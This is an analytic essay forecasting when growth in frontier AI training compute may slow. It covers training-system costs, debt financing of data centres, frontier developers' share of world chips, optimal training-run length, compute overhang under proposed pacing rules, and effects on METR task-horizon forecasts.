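2030: $140 billion × 2.35² ≈ $770 billion

Nesov called the 2028 figure borderline plausible. He thought the 2030 system probably could not be built unless AI had become far more capable by then. Once budgets stop rising, training runs can grow only as chips improve.

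The first of these projections was somewhat low on cost. Nesov's 2026 system has the computing power of about 1.1 million H100s. Colossus 2 had reached almost exactly that by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), at a capital cost of $35.8 billion, over 40% more than the projected $25 billion. Epoch AI expected the site's cost to reach $58 billion in early 2027 as it grew.

A reader of Nesov's essay objected that Nvidia's large profit margins would shrink, making each system cheaper. Nesov replied that removing the margin would save at most about 60% of the cost. That would cut a $770 billion cost to about $310 billion, but costs rise 2.35-fold a year, so the saving would pay for only one more year of growth.

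The sites planned for 2028 are smaller than the projection requires. The largest one Epoch AI tracks is Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, at about 2.26 GW. Colossus 2 cost about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, and at that price Fairwater Wisconsin would cost about $86 billion. A developer that wanted a $140 billion system in 2028 would probably have to link several sites for a single training run. According to Epoch AI, companies have done this at smaller scale, but it is still uncommon.

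### Borrowing against future revenue

Anthropic is a good test of whether developers can raise this much money. In November 2025 it announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt that investors had since committed to the project, much of it before Anthropic's revenue jumped in 2026.

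About $34.5 billion of this pays for more than 1 GW of Google's TPU chips. A company created for the purpose borrows the money, buys the racks and leases them to Anthropic for five years. The lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the racks if Anthropic stops paying. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, has promised to cover losses on most of the debt. The lenders fall into three groups:

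| Debt | Broadcom's support | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | yes | 1 percentage point above US government bonds |
| $24 billion | yes | 5.75% |
| $4.5 billion | no | 8.5% |

The gap between 5.75% and 8.5% is roughly the extra interest lenders charge for relying on Anthropic itself. This gap overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the lenders without that promise are also repaid last. Still, some investors were willing to put $4.5 billion into a deal that depended on Anthropic's payments and the resale value of used chips.

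The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centers with 1.43 GW of IT power. Developers borrow to build them and lease them to Fluidstack, a cloud company that supplies Anthropic. Google covers part of the losses if Fluidstack fails to pay. Epoch AI concluded that financing is unlikely to be the limit on frontier computing in the near term. Broadcom and its partners want to use the same method for more than 20 GW by 2028. At the price of the first deal, the chips alone would cost about $690 billion.

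Most of the money for that plan has yet to be raised. The arrangement also depends on suppliers whose income comes partly from AI. If demand for AI fell, Anthropic might miss its payments just as Broadcom was selling fewer chips. Broadcom can absorb up to $29 billion on this deal, but it would find it harder to make twenty such promises.

The hyperscalers can lend their credit to smaller companies only while their own finances are strong. Epoch AI compared the capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. From mid-2023 to early 2026, capital expenditure grew about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. On those trends, the five companies' combined capital expenditure would equal their combined cash flow by about the third quarter of 2026. Oracle had already passed that point, but Microsoft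 would not reach it until 2028.

After the two lines cross, the gap widens quickly. Suppose that spending and cash flow both stood at $700 billion in 2026, close to the more than $690 billion of capital expenditure that FactSet (2026) expected for the fiscal year:

| Year | Capital expenditure, growing 70% | Cash flow, growing 23% | Outside money needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $700 billion | $700 billion | none |
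| 2027 | $1,190 billion | $861 billion | $329 billion |
| 2028 | $2,023 billion | $1,059 billion | $964 billion |

The companies remain profitable and have already started raising money from investors. Alphabet sold $85 billion of new shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash flow alone*, and Amazon issued bonds. Raising a few hundred billion dollars in 2027 therefore looks achievable. Raising almost a trillion dollars in 2028 would be much harder unless AI revenue had also increased their cash flow.

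Smaller cloud companies already find it hard to raise money. In a sponsored article in The Information, executives from CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda described capital as the main obstacle to building. Lenders worry that chips lose their value in about six years and that a handful of customers account for most of the demand. The executives disputed both worries, but their companies have a reason to do so because they want cheaper loans. They also said that money is always available for a project once a customer with a strong credit rating has signed a contract, which is consistent with Anthropic's deals relying on Google and Broadcom.

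Whether anyone pays for the systems of 2028 and 2030 depends mostly on revenue. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August. If that revenue then doubled every year, it would reach about $1.7 trillion by August 2030, and a $770 billion system would cost less than half of one year's revenue. If it grew 50% a year, it would reach about $530 billion, which is less than the system would cost.

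Revenue jumped when coding agents became useful enough to sell widely in late 2025, but You and Bye do not know whether the jump is more likely to fade, as ChatGPT's first surge did, or to repeat each time models learn to do another kind of work. They note that growth may have slowed slightly within 2026, though the reported figures are too rough to be sure.

### How much of the world's computing is left

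Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the five frontier developers with the most AI computing power probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller AI companies, cloud customers, image and video generation, and social media recommender systems. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the total.

These shares depend on how many chips were running. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were in use, and if it takes six, about 12 million were. A longer delay means the frontier developers already had a larger share and have less room to grow.

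As long as there are other users to outbid, a developer can grow faster than the industry. Epoch AI's example starts with two developers that together have 20% of the world's computing. They quadruple their computing power each year while the world total triples, so they grow a third faster:

share after *t* years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^*t*

They reach 40% in about two and a half years and 80% in just under five. Epoch AI chose a tripling world total because that was the growth in 2025. Its later estimate, in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, was that world capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate the room runs out sooner:

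| Years from the start | Share if the world total triples | Share if it grows 2.6-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 31% |
| 2 | 36% | 47% |
| 3 | 47% | 73% |
| 4 | 63% | over 100%, which is impossible |
| 5 | 84% | |

If growth is counted from the end of 2025, the two developers would have 80% of the world's computing by late 2030 in Epoch AI's example, and by early 2029 at the slower rate of world growth. The true limit should come earlier, because Google, Meta and SpaceXAI want the same chips. If the five largest developers started with just under half of the world's computing and quadrupled their computing each year, they would have nearly all of it sometime between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

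After that, frontier developers' compute can grow only as fast as the industry's. A dollar buys about 49% more computing power each year, so the industry would need to raise spending about 2.7-fold a year to keep quadrupling its compute annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029. A trillion dollars is almost 1% of the world's economic output, and Epoch AI considers such growth feasible only if AI greatly speeds up the economy.

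A developer can also grow its training runs by giving them a larger share of its own computing power. Suppose OpenAI's final runs used about 5% of its chips in 2025, and its total computing power grew only as fast as the world's, 2.6-fold a year. If it still wanted training compute to grow fivefold a year, the share going to final runs would need to rise 1.9-fold a year, reaching about 18% after two years and 36% after three. OpenAI might manage this for two years, but a third would take a lot of chips away from customers and experiments.

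### How long a training run is worth continuing

Part of the growth in training compute has come from longer training runs. Using data on 38 models, Epoch AI found that training time for frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It estimates that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, because a developer that starts early is stuck with older chips and methods.

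To see where the nine months comes from, suppose a developer wants a model ready on a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the chips more time to work. But Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold for the same money, or about 4.05-fold together, so a run that starts a year earlier gets about a quarter as much from each month of work. For a run lasting *L* years:

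value of the run = *L* × 4.05^(−*L*)

This is largest when *L* = 1 ÷ ln(4.05) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months, which is also Epoch AI's median estimate. The formula assumes that the developer cannot switch to better methods partway through.

| Length of run | Value, compared with the best length |
|---|---|
| 2 months | 50% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
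| 18 months | 70% |

Most of the benefit of a long training run comes in the first six months. Extending a run from six months to nearly nine uses over 40% more computing but improves the result by only about 6%, so a developer might reasonably stop well before the limit. Faster progress in algorithms would shorten the best length further. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is between 6.1 and 14.2 months.

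If training runs keep getting longer at the rate seen since 2020, they would reach the limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Without the 1.4-fold contribution from longer runs, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once, if they can get them.

Some leading runs seem to be much shorter than this trend suggests. If Dylan Patel is right that Anthropic pre-trained Mythos in about two months, the company could still make its pre-training three times as long. Time spent on post-training would limit that increase, but Anthropic has not published how long it takes. A developer in this position will probably reach the duration limit after 2027.

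### The four dates and the evidence from 2026

| Reason for slowing | When it would slow training compute | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longer lead times | 2026–2027 | Gigawatt sites take about two years; OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending still grows three- to fourfold a year |
| Cost of one system | between 2028 and 2030 | A 2026 system cost more than projected, but lenders financed nearly $50 billion for Anthropic |
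| Share of world computing | 2027–2028 for five developers, 2029–2030 for two | World capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, below the 2025 rate |
| Length of training runs | around May 2027 | One leading run reportedly took about two months |

The date when money becomes tight affects the date when chips run short. If money becomes tight in 2028, frontier developers will buy up the world's chips more slowly and can keep increasing their share for longer. If their revenue keeps tripling, they will have the money for more chips but will run out of chips to buy sooner.

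The best direct test would be the training compute of the largest models of 2026, which developers have not published. In Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (2026), the estimates cover pre-training only and assume three months at 40% utilization:

| Year of model | Power used for pre-training | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth from the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.3 GW | 1.3e27 | |
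| 2027 | 1 GW | 6e27 | 4.6× |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2e28 | 3.3× |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8e28 | 4× |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1e29 | 1.3× |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2e29 | 2.2× |

Nesov projects that training compute will grow by an average of almost fourfold a year until 2029 and about 1.7-fold a year after that. The later figures depend on an outside forecast of the world's AI capacity and a guess at how much of it one company could use for pre-training, so the exact year when growth slows is uncertain.

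Nesov's figure for 2026 is only about a quarter of the 5e27 FLOP that growth of fivefold a year from Grok 4 would give by December. This could mean that growth in training compute has already begun to slow, but the evidence is weak. Nesov leaves out post-training, for which xAI used a lot of compute on Grok 4, and the models he has in mind came out before the end of the year. The hardware for a larger run also existed. Colossus 2, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents running at 40% utilization for three and a half months, could have produced about 4e27 FLOP if SpaceXAI had not shared it with other users.

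Growth in the computing power of newly sold chips has clearly slowed from its peak of about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Europe 2031's more pessimistic *Compute Forecast* estimates that world capacity is growing about 2.2-fold a year and projects that annual growth will slow to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of the shortage of EUV machines.

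Epoch AI's publications differ on whether current growth can last. According to its trends dashboard, growth appears set to continue through 2030, but according to its analysis of frontier developers' share, it cannot last unless the world changes fundamentally soon. The second view is better supported for developers' total computing, because they cannot keep growing faster than the industry once they use most of its chips. Training compute has more room to grow, since final training runs still use a small part of each developer's total.

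The construction schedule may slow the growth of the largest training runs before any of these limits fully applies. Until sites much larger than Colossus 2 open in late 2027, a developer that wants a much larger run will have to link sites or train for longer.

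## Whether the slowdown would last once the data centers are built

Much larger data centers should open from late 2027, but they will end a slowdown only if a lack of data centers caused it. A developer that is waiting for a data center can train a larger model once the center opens. If investors have stopped paying for larger systems, new data centers would help only a little. If developers slow down by choice or because the law requires it, they may keep acquiring chips, which could allow a sudden jump when the restriction ends.

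### Waiting for larger sites

The years 2024 to 2026 are a partial test, because pre-training growth stalled at several leading developers and later resumed. OpenAI had trained each whole-numbered GPT model with roughly 100 times the compute of the one before, according to Epoch AI, but it used less compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The largest training runs kept growing about fivefold a year, but they often did not produce the best models.

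A shortage of chips explains part of this. A GPT-5 on the old pattern would have needed about 1e27 FLOP for pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* On H100s at 40% utilization, finishing that in three months (7.9 million seconds) takes:

1e27 FLOP ÷ (1e15 FLOP/s × 0.4 × 7.9e6 s) ≈ 316,000 H100s

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 400,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 1.7 million a year later. The run would have taken almost 80% of the company's computing power at the start of 2025, but less than a fifth at the start of 2026.

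OpenAI also had a cheaper way to improve its models, the post-training techniques behind GPT-5. But making models larger still improved them. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, and GPT-4.5 did at least as well as that trend predicted for a model trained with ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute.

Developers could not keep improving models for long by scaling up post-training alone. They had typically spent about 1% as much compute on post-training as on pre-training, and by one estimate they could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would match pre-training compute in eight months, and increasing it further would then require much more total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

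OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, called it the first model OpenAI had trained on more than 100,000 GPUs (AI chips). In December 2026, Our World in Data, which charts Epoch AI's database, reported that Astra had the highest estimated training compute of any model, at about 9.4e26 FLOP, nearly twice the figure for Grok 4, the previous record holder.

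The estimate is consistent with the hardware. At 40% utilization, 100,000 Blackwell chips would need about 109 days to perform that many operations. The tracking page *GPT 6* dates pre-training to roughly January to July 2026, which is long enough to allow for interruptions or a start on fewer chips. The total also includes post-training, according to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*.

| OpenAI model | Main year of training | Training compute (FLOP) | Growth a year since the previous row |
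|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2022 | 2e25 | |
| GPT-4.5 | 2024 | about 2e26 | 3.2× |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about 9.4e26 | 2.2× |

So the pause ended, but OpenAI's training compute did not return to its earlier trend. Another developer may have trained a larger model, since many of the newest leading models have no training compute estimate.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that 400,000 more GPUs would come online next. A run of the same length on 400,000 similar chips would use about 3.8e27 FLOP, four times as much as Astra. But Park Ji-eun (2026) pointed out in *Jensen Huang: 400,000 more GPUs to come online* (in Korean) that Huang did not say when the chips would start or what they were for.

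This history only partly supports the idea that the wait for hardware is temporary. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, so new sites were opening throughout the pause. The company could have trained a larger model sooner by giving up some of its experiments, which used far more computing power than its final training runs.

When a delayed data center opens, a developer's compute can start growing again without making up the lost time. Suppose a developer's training compute grows fourfold a year and a construction delay sets that growth back six months. Since 4^0.5 = 2, the developer has half the compute it would otherwise have had from then on, unless it builds faster than planned.

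Larger projects also take longer, so a developer that opens one site and starts a bigger one waits longer for the second. The waits keep growing only while projects keep getting bigger. Once budgets level off, companies can order similar buildings every year, and the price of computing becomes the main limit.

### When budgets stop rising

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov calculated how slow growth would be after that. He estimated that the speed of a frontier training system would rise about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. Improving price-performance accounts for about 1.4-fold of this, and larger budgets account for the rest. If budgets rise until 2028 and then stay flat:

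2022 to 2028: 3.55^6 ≈ 2,000-fold

time for the next 2,000-fold: ln(2,000) ÷ ln(1.4) ≈ 22.6 years

Repeating an increase that took six years would take until about 2050. The calculation assumes that AI does not earn enough by the late 2020s to justify still larger systems. Nesov did not particularly expect that, but he could not rule it out.

Training compute has so far grown more slowly than Nesov assumed. He expected the systems of 2026 to train models with about 4e27 FLOP, and the estimate for Astra is less than a quarter of that. From GPT-4 to Astra, OpenAI's training compute grew 47-fold in four years, or about 2.6-fold a year. Six years at that rate would increase compute 320-fold, and repeating that increase at 1.4-fold a year would take about 17 years. The gap between six years and 22 therefore depends partly on how fast the boom was, though the slow rate afterward would be the same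 in either case.

Readers of the essay suggested several reasons why growth might be faster than 1.4-fold, including that chip designers would have to accept lower profits. Nesov estimated that this would save at most 2.8 of the 22 years. If prices fell quickly, most of the benefit would come before 2030, making later growth look even slower by comparison. He later estimated that Nvidia's margin was only about a quarter of a data center's cost, so removing it would save less than one year.

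Another reader started from the supply of chips instead of budgets. With the length of training runs fixed:

growth in training compute = growth in chip production × growth in computing per unit of chip area × growth in the share of chips that one run uses

For the next few years, the reader multiplied annual growth factors of 1.65, 1.35 and 1.5 to get about 3.3-fold growth a year, close to Nesov's rate. Once AI can no longer take over wafers from other buyers, the reader expected chip production to grow 1.3-fold a year, computing per unit of area to grow 1.2-fold, and the share used by one run to stop growing. Growth would then slow to about 1.56-fold a year.

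Nesov arrived at almost the same number by allowing budgets to grow slowly. His comparison was the dot-com boom. Around 2000, the largest telecommunications projects cost $19 billion to $26 billion in 2025 dollars. Twenty-five years later, the largest technology companies could invest about $80 billion a year, three to four times as much. If the largest AI companies of 2050 could likewise invest three times $140 billion a year, and put two years of investment into one training system, it would cost:

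3 × $140 billion × 2 = $840 billion

That is six times the cost of the 2028 system. A sixfold larger budget adds as much compute as about five years of chip improvement, so the second 2,000-fold increase would be complete around 2045. Over the whole period, budgets would grow by about 10% a year.

| Assumption after 2028 | Growth a year | Time for the next 2,000-fold | Approximate date |
|---|---|---|---|
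| Flat budgets, price-performance up 30% a year | 1.3× | 29 years | 2057 |
| Flat budgets, price-performance up 40% a year (Nesov's essay) | 1.4× | 22.6 years | 2050 |
| Flat budgets, price-performance up 49% a year | 1.49× | 19 years | 2047 |
| Budgets up 10% a year, price-performance up 40% | 1.54× | 17.6 years | 2045 |
| Chip production up 30% a year, computing per unit of area up 20% | 1.56× | 17 years | 2045 |

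The 30% and 49% figures both come from Epoch AI. The first is a rough historical rate, and the second is the rate since 2023. The difference between them moves the date by ten years, more than any plausible fall in chip margins would. Two estimates agree on 2045, but this only modestly supports that date, because one rests on a single historical comparison and the other on a guess about chip plants that its author thought might be too optimistic.

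Chips might also improve more slowly if spending on them stops rising, because part of the money from chip sales pays for the research behind the next generation. One participant in the discussion estimated that computing per unit of chip area had been rising about 1.35-fold a year, with 1.25-fold from packing transistors more densely and 1.1-fold from better chip design. The participant expected this growth to average 1.25-fold a year until 2045 without AGI. Falling costs per unit of area would add another 1.1-fold a year, so computing per dollar would rise about 1.4-fold a year.

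The reply was that denser transistors have also required ever larger research budgets. Phone makers may fund some of that research, but AI is becoming the main source of money. Nesov said he extrapolated the 1.4-fold rate from a long trend that has survived many changes in chipmaking, and that he could not derive it from known future technology. A further slowdown in chip progress would push the date past 2050.

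Actual spending would probably not follow a smooth curve. Nesov expected a slowdown around 2029 or 2030 to bankrupt many AI and cloud companies, and expected spending to fall in the early 2030s and then grow faster from a lower level.

### What finished buildings save

Nesov later considered what happens when companies no longer need so many new buildings. Owners replace chips every few years, but the building, grid connection and generators can last much longer. Take a training system that costs $200 billion, of which $140 billion is for computing hardware that stays at the leading edge for two years:

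| Situation | Cost a year |
|---|---|
| Buying the hardware and building the sites over two years | $100 billion |
| Installing new hardware in existing sites every two years | $70 billion |
| Renting the newest hardware for a year, at about a third of its price | about $45 billion |

Renting chips costs less than buying them because the owner can rent them to someone else once they are no longer the newest. A tenant could get about twice as much computing for the $100 billion a year that one system required during construction. This is a one-time gain, equal to about two years of price-performance improvement at 1.4× a year (1.4² ≈ 2).

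The finished buildings account for only part of that saving. They reduce the yearly cost from $100 billion to $70 billion, about as much as one year of chip improvement would. The rest comes from renting chips for only part of their working lives. OpenAI and Anthropic already rent most of their computing, so they would gain less than two years when construction ends.

Existing sites would at least have enough electricity for some growth. Chips keep becoming more energy-efficient, so a site with a fixed power supply can support about 1.3 to 1.4 times as much computing each year. A flat budget also buys about that much more computing each year, so electricity would probably not slow growth much further. Owners could also connect older sites with fast fiber and use several for one training run.

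But older data centers may not easily support new chips. A rack of Nvidia's planned Rubin Ultra system would draw about 600 kilowatts, several times as much as a 72-chip rack from 2025. An owner may have to replace much of the cooling and wiring even if the site has enough power.

### Why flat spending still adds computing power

Epoch AI argues that a slowdown around 2029 would not be a "wall", since companies that spend the same amount each year still add chips to the ones they have. For example, suppose the world's computing capacity has just tripled from 100 units to 300, so the last year's purchases added 200. Spending then stays flat while price-performance improves 1.4-fold a year:

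| Years of flat spending | Capacity added | Total capacity | Growth in the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 300 | 3.0× |
| 1 | 280 | 580 | 1.9× |
| 2 | 392 | 972 | 1.7× |
| 3 | 549 | 1,521 | 1.6× |
| 4 | 768 | 2,289 | 1.5× |
| 5 | 1,076 | 3,365 | 1.5× |

Annual growth in capacity stays above 1.4-fold for years because, after such a fast increase, one year's purchases are large compared with everything bought before. Capacity rises about fivefold in three years, whereas continued tripling would have raised it 27-fold. Annual growth then approaches 1.4-fold.

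The table assumes that nobody retires any chips. This makes little difference at first, because few chips are old after a period of rapid growth. If owners scrapped every chip after six years, they would have removed only about 6% of the total by the end of the sixth year.

A moderate fall in spending would not shrink capacity either. If spending suddenly halved in the first year and stayed there, companies would add 140 units instead of 280, and capacity would still grow 1.5-fold. Capacity would shrink only if companies retired old chips faster than they installed new ones.

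This growth in the total helps most with experiments and with serving users, which can run on chips of different ages and in different places. A training run that uses only the newest hardware gains less, because its size depends mainly on the computing power the developer has bought in the last year or two. That amount grows only about 1.4-fold a year when budgets are flat. A developer could still make the run larger by adding older chips or taking chips from other work.

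### What happens to chips during a restriction

Restricting training does not by itself stop companies from buying chips. Suppose a law freezes the size of training runs for a year while the world's computing capacity keeps growing at its recent rate of 2.6-fold a year. When the law expires, a developer could start a run 2.6 times as large without waiting for new construction. If algorithms had also improved threefold in that year, effective compute could rise nearly eightfold in one step. Critics of pauses call this stored-up potential a compute overhang and worry that society would have less time to adjust to one large step than to several smaller ones. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt progress and then resume it in a worse position.

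The accumulated chips would not normally put a developer ahead of where it would have been without the law, because it would have bought the same chips anyway and used them for larger runs sooner. In this example, the jump only returns training compute to its old path. Investors might also buy fewer chips during a long restriction, because much of a new chip's value comes from training better models. A developer could exceed the old path only if it saved money during the restriction and spent it on an unusually large run afterward.

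A developer also finds other uses for its chips while its largest training runs are not growing. During the pause in pre-training, OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. OpenAI then trained Astra on the equivalent of about 250,000 H100s, or 15% of what it had at the end of 2025, because it also needed chips for customers and experiments. The end of a legal freeze might produce a larger jump in the size of training runs, because every developer would have a reason to move chips into training at the same time.

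These effects matter less for the restriction that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to make future models more capable, and to let a government agency lengthen the wait.

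At the recent growth rate, the world's computing capacity would increase by 17% in 60 days and 27% in 90. But developers could use those chips throughout, either to serve customers or to continue research with older models, so very little computing power would sit unused. They would mainly have to postpone using the new model to help with research, and they would face another wait with the next major model.

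In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project used its forecasting model to estimate how much delay would remain after developers had made up what time they could:

| Restriction | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait, from January 2027 | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
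| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |

The estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. All the figures are medians from very wide ranges.

The group also modeled a six-week delay to one pre-training run while other research continued. This postponed dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true delay would be slightly longer. The developer would recover about 95% of the lost time. This result supports the critics' view that developers can make up most of the time lost to a pause in one activity. It also suggests that a wait repeated with every model would have a more lasting effect.

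Anthropic has adopted mild versions of both measures. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that it has delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. OpenAI had already paused Astra's reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards successful answers, from August 14 to 28, and it released the model six days after resuming. The two-week pause left little time for chips to accumulate.

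In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose limiting how much of a company's computing power goes to making AI more capable and moving the rest to customers and safety work, so the chips would stay in use. In their example, the share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. Auditors would check how each company used its chips. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15% from January 2027 would delay a rapid acceleration of AI research by a year.

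This would avoid wasting the chips, but a developer could switch them back. Suppose a company starts with 100 units of computing power and grows 2.6-fold in a year under the limits in their example:

| | Total computing power | Capabilities research with the limit | Capabilities research without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 19 | 64 |
| After one year | 260 | 49 | 166 |

If the limit then ended, computing for capabilities research could rise 3.4-fold almost at once, from 49 units to 166. The company would still have missed the discoveries it could have made that year with the extra computing power. A regulator could slow the return by raising the limit in steps, and the audits would make those steps easier to enforce.

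Some supporters of a slowdown see the accumulation of chips as an advantage. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can risk slowing down because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. As AI takes over more research and other work, the larger stock of chips would let the country catch up quickly if it had to. The argument depends on the United States keeping that advantage during the slowdown, and Parrack considers the possibility that export controls fail.

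The longer a training freeze lasts, the more computing capacity can build up before it ends. Lifland thinks that reducing the risks enough would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. If capacity grew 2.6-fold a year, it would increase almost 18-fold in three years. After a three-year freeze, developers could make a very large jump in training compute unless governments also limited the supply of chips or lifted the freeze gradually.

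## How slower compute growth would affect AI capabilities

If R&D compute grew half as fast, the length of task that AI agents can complete would probably also grow about half as fast. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) derives this rule from past growth in both and uses it to estimate how long a slowdown would delay future AI abilities. AI agents improved much faster in 2026 than the rule implies, so the paper's forecast dates now look too late. By the same arithmetic, a slowdown would still delay the hardest tasks most, because they require the most further growth in task length.

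### Task length as a measure of capability

The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its researchers time skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and give the same tasks to an AI agent. They then fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to how long a task takes people. The 50% *time horizon* is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and is shorter.

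METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take people that long. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), reports that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which is about 3.3-fold growth a year.

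Whitfill and colleagues start with an equation for the horizon, *Y*:

*Y* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

*C* is training compute and *A* is the gain from better algorithms, so *A* × *C* is effective compute. *F* is the unknown function that turns effective compute into a time horizon. A second equation, borrowed from the economics of research, describes how fast algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1−β) × *E*^λ

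*E* is the compute that a developer spends on experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments speed up discovery more, and a larger β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by *A* shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β. That rate stays steady only if experiments grow fast enough to make up for the rising difficulty:

growth of *A* = (λ ÷ β) × growth of *E*

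Whitfill and colleagues then assume that training and experiments each take a constant share of R&D compute. This gives their main result:

growth of *Y* = *s* × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute

Here *s* is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises 1% and the algorithms stay the same. They estimate *s* at about 0.454 and use a value of 0.95 for λ ÷ β from earlier work, so the horizon grows about 0.89 times as fast as compute.

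Compute growth raises the horizon by allowing larger training runs and more of the experiments that improve algorithms. Both effects grow in proportion to compute, so halving the growth of compute halves both. If algorithms improved at the same rate regardless of how many experiments developers ran, only the first effect would weaken, and horizon growth would fall by about a quarter.

The proportion holds only if *s* stays constant. Because the horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, Whitfill and colleagues infer that *s* is constant. A constant *s* makes *F* a power law, in which every doubling of effective compute multiplies the horizon by the same factor, 2^0.454 ≈ 1.37.

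To test this, they compared models that used the same algorithms but different amounts of training compute, drawn from Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families. They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated the other horizons from scores on standard tests. This gave 30 data points covering about four tenfold increases in compute. They fitted one slope to all the data but let the starting level differ for each combination of model family and test. The shared slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

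The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which gave the largest less data than was ideal for its size. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949. A curve with diminishing returns fitted slightly better, at 0.972. Whitfill and colleagues did not consider the test decisive, since it covers only two model families and provides some evidence that *s* falls as models grow.

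### Why harder milestones slip more

Whitfill and colleagues projected future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecast to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025. In their projection, OpenAI's compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and then more slowly. Compared with the old trend, this would delay a one-month horizon at 50% reliability from 2029 to 2033, and one at 80% reliability by seven years.

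The delay depends on how far away a milestone is when growth slows:

delay = doublings still needed × extra time per doubling

The published delays roughly match a doubling time that rises from 7 months to about 22, or 15 extra months per doubling. The 80% horizon has been about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, which puts it about 2.3 doublings behind (2^2.3 ≈ 5). If the 50% horizon needs 3 more doublings to reach a month when growth slows, the 80% horizon needs 5.3:

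| Doublings still needed | Time at 7 months each | Time at 22 months each | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 months | 22 months | 1.3 years |
| 3 | 21 months | 66 months | 3.8 years |
| 5.3 | 37 months | 117 months | 6.6 years |

Slower compute growth would delay hard AI milestones more than easy ones, because hard milestones require several doublings of compute at the slower rate, and each doubling adds to the delay. Easy milestones would arrive before the slowdown or soon after it starts, so their dates would barely change.

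Diminishing returns would make the delays longer. With the curve that best fit the Llama and Qwen data, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon rises from two years to seven.

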